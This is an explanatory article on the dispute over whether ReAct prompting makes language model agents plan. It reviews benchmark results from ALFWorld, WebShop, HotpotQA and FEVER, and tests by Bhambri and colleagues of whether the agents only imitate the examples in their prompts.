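# Does ReAct prompting make language models plan? The dispute and how planning claims are tested

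## What ReAct prompting is and what planning would require

ReAct (from "reason" and "act") is a way of prompting a large language model to write short pieces of reasoning between the steps it takes in an environment, such as a simulated kitchen or a shopping website. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *ReAct*. They argued that the written reasoning helps a model make plans, keep track of them and adjust them when something goes wrong, and they reported that the same model succeeded more often with the reasoning than without it. The method spread quickly, but Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) argued in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* that it succeeds because the solved examples in the prompt closely resemble the task the model has to solve.

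The two camps do not always mean the same thing by planning. In automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, a plan has a strict definition, and a program can check whether a proposed plan meets it. In writing about language models, the word tends to mean almost any text that lists steps in advance. Much of the argument over ReAct is about which kind of planning its agents do.

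### Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting

A language model continues text. Its input, the prompt, can include an instruction and prompt examples, which are solved tasks for the model to follow. The usual terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contains several examples, each a context with its completion (say, an English sentence and its French translation), followed by a final context for the model to complete. The paper typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into GPT-3's input. With a single example the setting is one-shot, and with only an instruction it is zero-shot. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout, so the examples affect its output only as part of the input.

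This is commonly called in-context learning, but in a footnote Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch as it reads or recognises a pattern from its training. A later textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes few-shot prompting as providing a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. Neither account establishes how well the pattern generalises when the next task differs from the examples, and critics of ReAct later focused on this question.

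In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added intermediate steps, written in ordinary language, between the question and the answer in each few-shot example. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three. A standard few-shot example gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first works out that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and the model is supposed to write similar steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) before it answers.

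Wei and colleagues cautioned that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have arrived at its answer, but that what the model actually computed remains an open question. This caution applies to every kind of written reasoning.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes the whole chain in one go, without any new information from outside. If it gets a fact wrong in the first step, nothing in the procedure will correct it. ReAct addresses this by letting the model act between thoughts and read the results.

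### The ReAct loop

An LLM agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions in an environment and reads the results. Yao and colleagues describe it in standard notation. At time step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t from a set A of possible actions. The context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t), contains all observations so far and all earlier actions. The policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each action in that context.

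An LLM agent's context is text, and its policy is how the model continues that text. A surrounding program has the model write the next line, runs that line as a command, appends the result to the text and repeats the process.

ReAct's only change to this setup is to enlarge the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so that the agent can also "act" by writing a sentence, called a thought. An ordinary action changes or inspects the environment, and the context then grows by the action and the observation that follows. A thought leaves the environment unchanged, and the new context is (c_t, thought). In the household prompts, a thought is a line that begins with "think:", and the simulator returns "OK.", which gives the agent no information.

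A thought can therefore help only by changing the probabilities of later actions. If π(a | c_t, thought) equals π(a | c_t) for every action a, and the same holds at every later step, the thought made no difference, however sensible it reads. The formalism does not determine whether a thought will change these probabilities.

The language space L is unlimited, so learning to pick useful thoughts from it is hard, and Yao and colleagues rely on a model that already commands language well. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a handful of examples, without changing its weights.

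Each of these examples is a record of a person solving a task, complete with actions, thoughts and observations. For question answering, thoughts and actions strictly alternate. For tasks with many actions the thoughts are sparse, and the model decides for itself where to put them. In the household examples they do four jobs: they break the goal into parts, note when a part is complete, name the next part, and use common sense about where an object is likely to be. The comparison condition, Act-only, uses the same examples with the thoughts removed. (The Act-only example printed in the ReAct paper for a cleaning task still contains one thought, presumably by oversight.)

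In one of the household examples, which Bhambri and colleagues reprint in part, the goal is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The opening observation lists the furniture and fixtures in the room but not their contents. The record starts with two thoughts, which change nothing in the room. The first restates the job as finding a spray bottle, taking it and putting it on the toilet. The second is a list of likely places to look (four cabinets, the countertop, the toilet, the sink basins, the garbage can) and a proposal to check them one by one, starting with cabinet 1.

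For its first real action, the agent goes to cabinet 1, and the observation lists a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. It then goes to cabinet 2, opens it, and finds a candle and a spray bottle. The agent writes another thought, noting that it has found the spray bottle and needs to take it next. It takes the bottle, goes to the toilet and puts it there, which completes the task.

The thoughts in this record differ in whether they add information. The list of likely places draws on general knowledge about bathrooms that the observations do not contain. The thought about taking the bottle adds no fact, since the goal and the observation of the bottle are both already in the context. At most it brings them together just before the model writes its next line, which might affect that line a good deal or not at all.

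A person wrote the thoughts in this record, which is in the prompt as an example for the model to follow. In the version Bhambri and colleagues show, the new task that comes after it is to put a soap bottle in the toilet.

### ALFWorld and WebShop

The spray-bottle task comes from ALFWorld, a text game that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built to match ALFRED, an existing set of household tasks for a simulated robot. The game has six types of task. In the simplest, the agent finds an object and puts it somewhere. In three others, it must clean, heat or cool the object first. In the fifth, it places two objects of the same kind, and in the sixth, it examines an object by holding it and switching on a lamp. The first five types therefore all involve finding, taking and placing objects.

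The benchmark has 3,553 training tasks and another 134 set in rooms that do not occur in training. Yao and colleagues evaluated ReAct on these 134 "unseen" tasks. The label fits an agent trained on the other rooms, but a ReAct agent's prompt includes examples of the same type of task it is attempting, so for that agent "unseen" means a new room and not a new kind of task.

ALFWorld is partially observable. The agent sees only the effect of its last action and what is at its current location, so it has to open drawers and cabinets to learn what they hold. The simulator keeps the full state as a list of facts, for instance that the player is at the microwave, a mug is in the microwave and the microwave is closed. Opening the microwave replaces "closed" with "open" in that list. If the agent tries something impossible, such as cleaning a knife away from a sink, the simulator returns "Nothing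 happens" without giving a reason, and the agent has to work out what was missing. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) still uses the environment, running agents in it with a set of ten text actions.

WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock shopping site with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. It comes with 12,087 instructions written by crowd workers. Shunyu Yao is the first author of both the WebShop and ReAct papers. The site has four kinds of page: search, results, product and further details. The agent can type a query on the search page, but everywhere else it can only click a button, such as a product title, a size or "Buy". Buying ends the episode, so the agent cannot undo a purchase.

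The reward runs from 0 to 1. It is the fraction of the instruction's requirements that the product meets, apart from a factor that penalises the wrong type of product. The price limit counts as one requirement. For example, an instruction might ask for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. This sets four requirements: waterproof, soft sole, the colour and the price. A waterproof sneaker in the right colour at 60 dollars, but with a hard sole, earns 3/4. Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as a success. The agent never sees the product attributes used to calculate the reward and has to infer them from the text on the pages.

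### What a planning problem is

A planning problem in the strict sense has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the set of facts true at some moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it adds and deletes. If an action's preconditions are all in state s, the next state is s minus the deleted facts plus the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to turn the starting state into one that contains every fact in the goal. Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and ALFWorld's rules are also written in it.

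The standard small example is Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks between a table and stacks. It can hold one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, i.e. if the block is "clear". *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark for planning by language models, includes it, and so do many later studies. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
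|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| Put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, and it is hard to solve by working on the two halves of the goal one at a time.

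Starting with "A on B", the agent clears C away and stacks A on B. That half is now done, but B is stuck under A and cannot go onto C until A comes off again. Starting with "B on C" is no better, because B can go onto C at once, and then A lies buried under both. The efficient plan takes six actions, and to find it the agent has to see that putting B on C must wait until C is on the table, and that A must wait for B:

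| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | holding C; A and B on table, both clear |
| 2 | Put down C | holding C | all three on table and clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B on table, B clear, hand empty | holding B; A and C on table, both clear |
| 4 | Stack B on C | holding B, C clear | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |
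| 5 | Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | holding A; B on C; C on table; B clear |
| 6 | Stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

A validator checks a plan in this way. The best-known one is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). It starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and at the end checks whether every goal fact holds. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a study of how models correct their own reasoning, uses VAL to check plans for Blocksworld problems with 3 to 12 blocks.

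A plan can fail the check in two ways. If it has the agent stack A on B after step 2 and then pick up B, VAL stops at the pickup because B is not clear. If it ends after step 4, every action is possible but A is not on B, so the plan misses the goal. A plan that stacks A on B too early, takes it off again and then follows the right order has ten actions but is still valid, because validity doesn't depend on length.

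VAL is a sound verifier, meaning that it accepts a plan only if the plan works, provided the PDDL description of the problem is correct. Its verdict does not depend on who produced the plan, what reasoning came with it, or the names used in the problem. Some later tests make use of this by replacing words like "stack" with random strings.

ALFWorld only partly fits this description. In Blocksworld everything is visible, so an agent can write out the complete plan before it moves anything. Bhambri and colleagues give a four-action solution to ALFWorld's spray-bottle task: go to cabinet 2, take the bottle, go to the toilet, and put the bottle there. Only someone who already knew where the bottle was could have written that in advance. An agent that doesn't know this needs something more like a policy, with a rule for what to do if the bottle isn't in the cabinet.

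Mistakes are also easier to recover from in ALFWorld. An agent that looks in the wrong cabinet loses a step or two and can try the next one, whereas VAL rejects a written plan that contains a single impossible action, with no second attempt. An agent may therefore fail in ALFWorld because it searched poorly rather than planned poorly, and it may succeed with very little planning.

### Three meanings of "genuine"

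People who ask whether a ReAct agent's decision-making is genuine may be asking about any of three properties, each of which needs a separate test.

One is that the thoughts change the actions. To check this, a tester replaces or removes a thought in the context and sees whether the next actions change. Bhambri and colleagues address this in two of their three research questions, which ask whether it matters that the thoughts come between the actions instead of all at the start, and whether the content of the thoughts matters. In one prompt, they replace the task guidance with a stock phrase about taking a deep breath. A thought can change the actions without improving them, as when a mistaken thought sends the agent to the wrong room.

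Another property of planning is that the skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Bhambri and colleagues address this in their remaining question by varying how closely the prompt examples resemble the new task, for instance by using synonyms for the objects or taking the examples from a different task type. It is unclear how much transfer to expect. Somebody who can put one bottle on the toilet can surely put two there, and it seems fair to expect the same of an agent. Removing all the examples may be too demanding, though. Brown and colleagues point out that zero-shot tasks can be "unfairly hard" even for people, who may not be able to tell what form the answer should take.

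The most demanding property is that the agent weighs later consequences and checks its plan before committing to it. This involves lookahead, or judging an action by simulating what would follow from it. In the three-block problem, an agent with lookahead would notice that stacking A on B now would leave B stuck under A. Testing for this property requires problems where the tempting next step is a poor one, and a validator that checks whether the agent judged a plan correctly.

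A system can have some of these properties without having all three. Fast Downward, the classical planning program that ALFWorld's engine uses to keep track of the game, finds plans by searching through future states and writes no thoughts. An agent might follow its thoughts faithfully even though they only copy the wording of an example. It might also cope with a new type of household task by trying every cabinet in turn, without thinking further ahead than the next one. A good score on ALFWorld alone does not establish any of the three properties, since an agent with a well-matched example in its prompt could move a soap bottle to the toilet by following the spray-bottle record and changing little more than the name of the bottle and the cabinet it came from.

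## The case that reasoning between actions improves decisions

Yao and colleagues, who tested ReAct on PaLM-540B, begin their argument with how people do long tasks. Someone cooking a meal keeps track of progress in words (everything is cut, so it is time to heat the water), changes the plan when something is missing (there is no salt, so soy sauce will have to do) and notices when they need to look something up. People also act to help themselves think, for instance by opening the fridge to see what they could make. Yao and colleagues call these "reason to act" and "act to reason", and argue that each makes up for a weakness in the other.

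Actions supply the outside information that a chain of thought lacks, but an agent that writes no thoughts has to infer the right next action directly from a long record of observations. By step thirty of a household game, the lines showing that the agent is holding a knife and hasn't cleaned it yet may be far apart in that record. Writing a thought lets the agent work out part of the inference first and keep the result in the context, where every later step can use it.

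An example in the ReAct paper shows how a model can need both search and reasoning. It comes from FEVER, a benchmark in which the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. The claim is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film from 2010. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model lacked the release date, judged the year correct and accepted the claim. The Act-only agent looked up the date but failed to use it, and also accepted the claim. The ReAct agent made the same search, wrote that the film dates from 2007 and therefore not from 2010, and rejected the claim.

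### Household tasks

Yao and colleagues considered ALFWorld a test of planning because a game can have more than 50 locations and take even an expert policy more than 50 steps. For each of the six task types, they added thoughts to three solved games from the training set. Each prompt contained two of these three games in a particular order, which gave six prompts per task type and six complete runs over the 134 test games. The model always produced its most probable continuation, so any difference between runs came from the prompts.

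The table gives the percentage of games solved. ReAct-IM is a variant with more limited thoughts.

| Task type | Act-only, best of 6 | ReAct, average | ReAct, best of 6 | ReAct-IM, average | ReAct-IM, best of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 88 | 65 | 92 | 55 | 62 |
| Clean it first | 42 | 39 | 58 | 59 | 68 |
| Heat it first | 74 | 83 | 96 | 60 | 87 |
| Cool it first | 67 | 76 | 86 | 55 | 57 |
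| Examine it under a lamp | 72 | 55 | 78 | 23 | 39 |
| Place two objects | 41 | 24 | 41 | 24 | 33 |
| All games | 45 | 57 | 71 | 48 | 53 |

ReAct's worst run solved 48% of the games, more than the best Act-only run. BUTLER, an agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained on about 100,000 expert records per task type, solved 37% in the best of eight runs.

In one game, where the agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop, thoughts slowed the search for the knife but got the agent past the step where the Act-only agent failed. The Act-only agent found the knife on its second move, then tried to clean it at another countertop instead of the sink. The simulator returned "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated the same few commands until the record ends. The ReAct agent needed eleven moves to find the same knife because it followed its opening thought, which listed the cabinets and drawers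 before the countertops. Six of them were closed, and it opened none. Once it had the knife, it wrote that it now had to go to the sink and clean it, and it did.

The scores by task type partly fit this account. In the best-of-six results, ReAct's lead is largest on tasks where the agent has to clean, heat or cool an object before placing it (16, 22 and 19 points). These are the tasks with an intermediate step that the agent could forget. But placing two objects also requires the agent to remember what it has done, and the two methods tie at 41% on that task.

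Yao and colleagues used the ReAct-IM variant to test whether the content of the thoughts matters. It imitates *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which gave a robot's language model frequent feedback in words. They rewrote the thoughts in their examples to only break down the current goal or restate the current subgoal, leaving out any that note when a subgoal is complete, choose the next one or guess where an object might be. In one example, the line about needing to find a lettuce appears four times before the agent picks the lettuce up.

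In the knife game, the ReAct-IM agent set out to find "a clean knife", picked up the dirty one, put it on the countertop and then repeatedly tried to put it there again. Over all games the variant averaged 48%, against 57% for full ReAct, so more frequent thoughts did not make up for poorer ones. Yet it did much better than full ReAct on the cleaning tasks (59% against 39% on average), perhaps because the constant reminders kept the agent focused on cleaning. The model writes the ReAct-IM remarks itself, so the experiment compares two styles of thought. That makes it an imperfect test of internal reasoning against outside feedback, which is how Yao and colleagues describe it.

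The ReAct paper also describes an agent that failed a task but finished it after a person edited its thoughts, deleting an invented statement from one and adding hints to another. This is direct evidence that thoughts can steer actions, but it is a single case, and the hints gave the agent information that it had not worked out for itself.

### Shopping

On WebShop, Yao and colleagues tested the model on 500 instructions, with one example in the prompt. ReAct succeeded on 40.0% and Act-only on 30.1%. An agent trained on 1,012 human shopping records reached 29.1%, and further reinforcement learning on 10,587 instructions did not improve its success rate (28.7%). From Act-only to ReAct, the average reward rose much less than the success rate, from 62.3 to 66.6 out of 100, which suggests that the thoughts often helped the model make a fully right purchase instead of a partly right one.

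In one episode, the instruction asked for a 16-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under 50 dollars. The Act-only agent clicked the first result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars, and bought it, earning a reward of 0.125. The ReAct agent wrote a line comparing three results, opened the most promising one, chose the right flavour and the pack of 16, and earned the full reward. Just before choosing, however, it had written that the pack of 6 seemed good to buy, so at least one correct choice in this episode did not follow from the reasoning written for it.

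Human experts succeeded on 59.6% of the instructions. Yao and colleagues observed that the experts looked at far more products and rephrased their searches more often than the prompted agents did.

### Questions and fact-checking

The results on knowledge tasks are weaker. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The prompts contained six solved examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. The agent could search for a page and read its first five sentences, look up a string on the page, or give its answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept this search tool crude to make the model reason about what to retrieve.

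Their four basic conditions cover every combination of searching and reasoning:

| Method | Searches Wikipedia | Writes reasoning | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | no | no | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | no | yes | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Act-only | yes | no | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | yes | yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Adding thoughts to agents that search raised scores by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. For methods that do not search, written reasoning raised the HotpotQA score by 0.7 points and lowered the FEVER score by 0.8. Reasoning therefore helped slightly more when combined with actions, as the argument predicts, but the effects were small compared with those in ALFWorld. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored below standard prompting, in which the model answers from memory without any reasoning.

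ReAct did better when combined with self-consistency, a method that samples many chains of thought (21 here) and takes the most common answer. Self-consistency alone scored 33.4% on HotpotQA and 60.4% on FEVER. On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues switched from ReAct to self-consistency when ReAct had no answer after seven steps, which raised the score to 35.1%. On FEVER, the best result, 64.6%, came from starting with self-consistency and switching to ReAct if no answer won at least half of the samples. Specialised systems trained on these benchmarks still scored much higher, at 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

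Yao and colleagues investigated why ReAct trailed chain-of-thought on HotpotQA by hand-labelling 200 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Among the right answers, 14% of chain-of-thought's relied on something invented, compared with 6% of ReAct's. This is good evidence for the "act to reason" half of the argument, that looking things up keeps reasoning tied to facts.

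Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's. Often the model got stuck in a loop, repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues attributed the reasoning errors to ReAct's format, because alternating reasoning with actions gives the model less freedom in how it reasons. Another 23% of ReAct's failures occurred when a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering.

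These labels cast some doubt on the claim that thoughts help an agent handle surprises. An empty search result is about the simplest surprise an agent can meet, and the prompt examples show how to respond. In one, a search for "High Plains" returns a page listing two regions, and the next thought is to search for the American one instead. The model still got stuck in many cases, despite having such a pattern to follow. There is considerably better evidence, most of it from ALFWorld, that thoughts split up goals and keep track of progress.

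### Fine-tuning and a second model

Part of the difficulty may lie in learning the format from a few examples. Yao and colleagues also tested two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, on HotpotQA. ReAct was the worst of the four methods when they only prompted these models, but the best after they fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 3,000 records that had led to correct answers. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

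Their explanation is that fine-tuning on bare answers or chains of thought teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, whereas fine-tuning on ReAct records teaches it how to find facts. Much of that benefit comes from learning to search, which Act-only records also teach. The result suggests that a model can learn through training to combine thoughts and actions, an idea that later developers took much further with interleaved thinking. However, it comes only from question answering, and Yao and colleagues did not fine-tune models on ALFWorld or WebShop.

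Because outside researchers could not use PaLM at the time, the paper's appendix adds results for GPT-3. On ALFWorld, GPT-3 solved 78.4% of the games using the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, compared with PaLM's 70.9%. It also scored slightly higher on HotpotQA, and Yao and colleagues concluded that ReAct works across different models. *ReAct Prompting*, the code page for the paper, also gives results for the other two benchmarks, where GPT-3 scored lower than PaLM, with 54% against 62.2% on FEVER and 35.8% against 40% on WebShop. Neither the appendix nor the code page includes an Act-only run on GPT-3, so it is unknown how much the thoughts contributed to its scores.

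### What the comparison can show

The best-known ALFWorld figures, 71% for ReAct and 45% for Act-only, are each method's best result from six runs. Yao and colleagues left out that detail when they reported the figures in Google's announcement of the method. ReAct was ahead in all six pairs of runs, with relative gains of 33% to 90% and an average gain of 62%, so its advantage doesn't depend on comparing only the best runs. The paper gives no average for Act-only, but if ReAct's average of 57% was about 62% higher, Act-only's must have been near 35%.

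However, the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the prompts. Act-only's best scores on the six task types average 64%, far above its overall score of 45%, probably because each task-type score comes from the prompt that worked best for that type, while the overall score comes from a single run. If so, with the best prompt for every type, Act-only would solve roughly 64% of the games and ReAct roughly 75%, and the gap would shrink from 26 points to about 11. (Choosing prompts by their test results inflates both methods' scores.) On this reading, the thoughts helped in large part by making the agent less dependent on a lucky choice of examples.

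A harder problem for the claim is that the prompt examples matched the task type. ReAct and Act-only had the same examples, so the match alone cannot explain why ReAct did better, but it makes it unclear how the thoughts helped. In one prompt example, after picking up a lettuce, the person writes that the next step is to go to the sink and clean it. In the knife game, the agent wrote the same sentence with "knife" in place of "lettuce". The opening thoughts of the two records are almost as similar.

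The score would rise whether the agent worked out that a knife needs washing at a sink or only put a new noun into the sentence. Bhambri and colleagues later tried to tell the two apart by using examples that fit the task less well.

A ReAct prompt also gives the model advice that an Act-only prompt leaves out. It contains a person's explanation of how to do the task, including the subgoals, their order and where things tend to be, whereas an Act-only prompt shows only what the person did. To separate the value of that advice from the value of thinking at each step, Yao and colleagues would have needed a third condition with the same advice in one block at the start, which they did not include.

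The choice of benchmarks also matters. In *Language Agents*, a 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Shunyu Yao recalled building the first ReAct prototype around November 2021 for text adventure games such as *Zork*, where it did not work well because the games were too hard. During an internship at Google, Yao applied the same idea to Wikipedia and simpler text games, and it worked. Yao described having the idea first and then looking for problems to demonstrate it on. That is a normal way to develop a method, but it means that the published benchmarks are ones on which thoughts were likely to help.

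### How the loop became a default design

Developers took up ReAct quickly. Harrison Chase, who created the agent framework LangChain, said in the same interview that the paper appealed because its idea was so simple and general. LangChain's first demonstration gave a model a search tool and a calculator, and users could add their own tools. In *ReAct Agent*, part of the documentation for its testing software, the UK's AI Security Institute calls ReAct "the most common architecture used in agent frameworks". It recommends ReAct as the baseline for judging more complex agents and says it is surprisingly hard to improve on across varied tasks.

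Developers mainly adopted the loop. Chase distinguished three things people mean by ReAct: the prompt format, the practice of thinking before each action, and simply taking actions in a loop. Chase thought few developers still used the prompt format. The reference page for LangChain's *create_react_agent*, a function the company has since replaced, describes an agent that "calls tools in a loop until a stopping condition is met", which would fit an Act-only agent equally well. Yao considered the pairing of thoughts with tools the less trivial contribution, and pointed out that the standard tool-calling interfaces of the time did not include it. The popularity of these frameworks is therefore good evidence that acting in a loop is useful, but much weaker evidence that the thoughts are.

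## The case that ReAct agents imitate the examples in their prompts

A group at Arizona State University ran two tests that Yao and colleagues had not, gathering the same advice at the start of each example and using examples of a different task type. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) rewrote the examples in ReAct's ALFWorld prompts in twelve ways and measured how the scores changed. The expanded version by Bhambri and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025, adds WebShop, more models and an Act-only condition. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that a ReAct agent succeeds by retrieving and adapting the examples in its prompt, and that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts matters much.

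The suspicion that ReAct agents imitate their examples arose when an agent given examples of placing one object did badly at placing two, although it only needed to do the same thing twice. This failure led to the three questions about where the thoughts appear, what they contain, and how well the examples fit the new task.

### Twelve changes to the examples

Only the examples differ between conditions. The new task and the simulator are unchanged from the original code, and the model always produces its most probable continuation. Two versions of GPT-3.5 played all 134 test games. To save money, two versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus played only 60, ten of each type.

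Most of the sample lines below come from one example, in which the agent finds an apple in a garbage can and puts it on a side table.

| Change to the examples | Sample |
|---|---|
| Thoughts moved to the start | "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it." |
| Thoughts moved to the start and anonymised | "Once I find the object, next I need to take it." |
| Placebo thoughts | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." |
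| Order reversed within each thought | "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple (3)." |
| Failed actions added | "put apple 3 in/on sidetable", before the agent has picked it up |
| Failed actions with explanations | "Nothing happens because I do not have apple 3." |
| Synonyms for objects and places | "go to refrigerator 1" instead of "go to fridge 1" |
| Different goal location, pointless repeats | a second "go to diningtable 2", where there is still only a pineapple |
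| Shortest solution | "go to garbagecan 1" as the first move |
| One example from another task type | "use desklamp 1" in one of the two examples for a placing task |
| Both examples from another task type | "use desklamp 1" in both examples for a placing task |
| Six examples, one of each task type | the matching example comes last |

### Moving, replacing and removing the thoughts

The first six changes concern the thoughts. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games solved. GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-0613 are the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4.

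| Condition | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 34.3 | 44 | – | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts at start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Thoughts at start, anonymised | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
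| Failures | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Failures explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |

Moving the thoughts to the start helped all four OpenAI models, by 11 to 20 points. Claude did slightly worse, solving 30 games instead of 34. This is good evidence that an agent in ALFWorld doesn't need to think between its actions. Bhambri and colleagues point out that the thoughts can be moved only because nothing in the simulated house moves on its own. If the environment kept changing, nobody could write them in advance.

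Writing out the subgoals once, before acting, helped three of the four models that had an Act-only score. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude beat their Act-only scores by 12, 18 and 7 points, while GPT-4-0613 did worse. This counts against interleaving thoughts with actions, which is ReAct's particular contribution, but it gives some support to the older idea that a model acts better after writing down what it has to do.

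In the direct comparison, ReAct beat Act-only on GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude but lost to it on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-0613. The lead on GPT-3.5-Instruct is shaky, because Verma and colleagues originally reported ReAct's score as 44.7%, almost the same as Act-only's 44%. The GPT-4-0613 result is the most damaging to ReAct, since the model solved 42 of 60 games with no thoughts in the examples and only 16 with them.

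One set of records illustrates how thoughts can do harm. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf. The ReAct agent found the pencil and went to shelf 1, but wrote that it needed another shelf because this one was empty. It rejected shelf 2 because there was a mug on it. After many more thoughts, it concluded that the pencil could not go anywhere in the room. When the thoughts in the examples were moved to the start, the agent wrote one opening thought and completed the same task.

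In this record, the thoughts seem to have steered the agent in the wrong direction. That fits badly with Bhambri and colleagues' statement that the thoughts have minimal influence on performance. Removing them changed GPT-4-0613's score by 43 points, the largest effect in the table.

The placebo results also vary by model. If the content of the thoughts is irrelevant, a stock phrase about deep breaths should work as well as real advice. It worked slightly better on GPT-3.5-Turbo and both versions of GPT-4. But GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 50.7% to 41%, and Claude fell from 56.6% to 30%, well below its Act-only score. ReAct had beaten Act-only on just these two models. Plausibly, the content of the thoughts mattered for the models that benefited from thoughts, while the others did better with any change that removed the original thoughts. This is only a suggestion, because few models were tested,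 some of them on only 60 games.

Reversing the sentences within each thought made less difference, and Bhambri and colleagues count this as further evidence that the agents ignore their thoughts. But when introducing the test, they wrote that the order should not matter to an agent if the meaning stays the same. An agent that understood both sentences would pass the test just as well as one that used neither, so the result doesn't show whether the agents use their thoughts.

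They interpret the good scores with failed actions as a benefit of hindsight, since the examples warn the agent what not to do. A simpler explanation is that the prompt had no thoughts in it. Their diagram of this condition includes the original thoughts, but the full prompt in the appendix contains none. If they ran the prompt as printed, the condition is Act-only with two mistakes added, which would explain why GPT-4-0613 scored 60% on it, much closer to its Act-only result than to its ReAct result. The other three models with an Act-only score did 3 to 10 points better in this condition than with Act-only, so seeing mistakes may have helped a little.

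The best evidence of imitation in this part of the study is in what the agents wrote. When the examples contained no thoughts, the agents wrote none. When the examples were anonymised, the agent looking for a pencil began by copying a sentence word for word, saying that the object "is more likely to appear in one of the different locations". The sentence gave no clue about where to look, yet the agent went on to complete the task. With the ordinary ReAct prompt, the agent reused the example's sentence about where an apple is likely to be, but replaced the fridge and dining tables with a desk, drawers and shelves, which are sensible places to look for a pencil.

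Bhambri and colleagues also counted how often a thought led to an action that the simulator rejected. This happened 40% of the time with GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They conclude that the models cannot put their thoughts into practice, but showing this would also require the rejection rate for actions that don't follow a thought, which they don't report.

### Changing how well the examples fit

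The remaining changes keep the thoughts between the actions but make the examples less like the new task. The scores are again percentages of ALFWorld games solved.

| Condition | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50 |
| New goal location, repeats | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
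| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Six examples | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50 |
| One from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20 | 60 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

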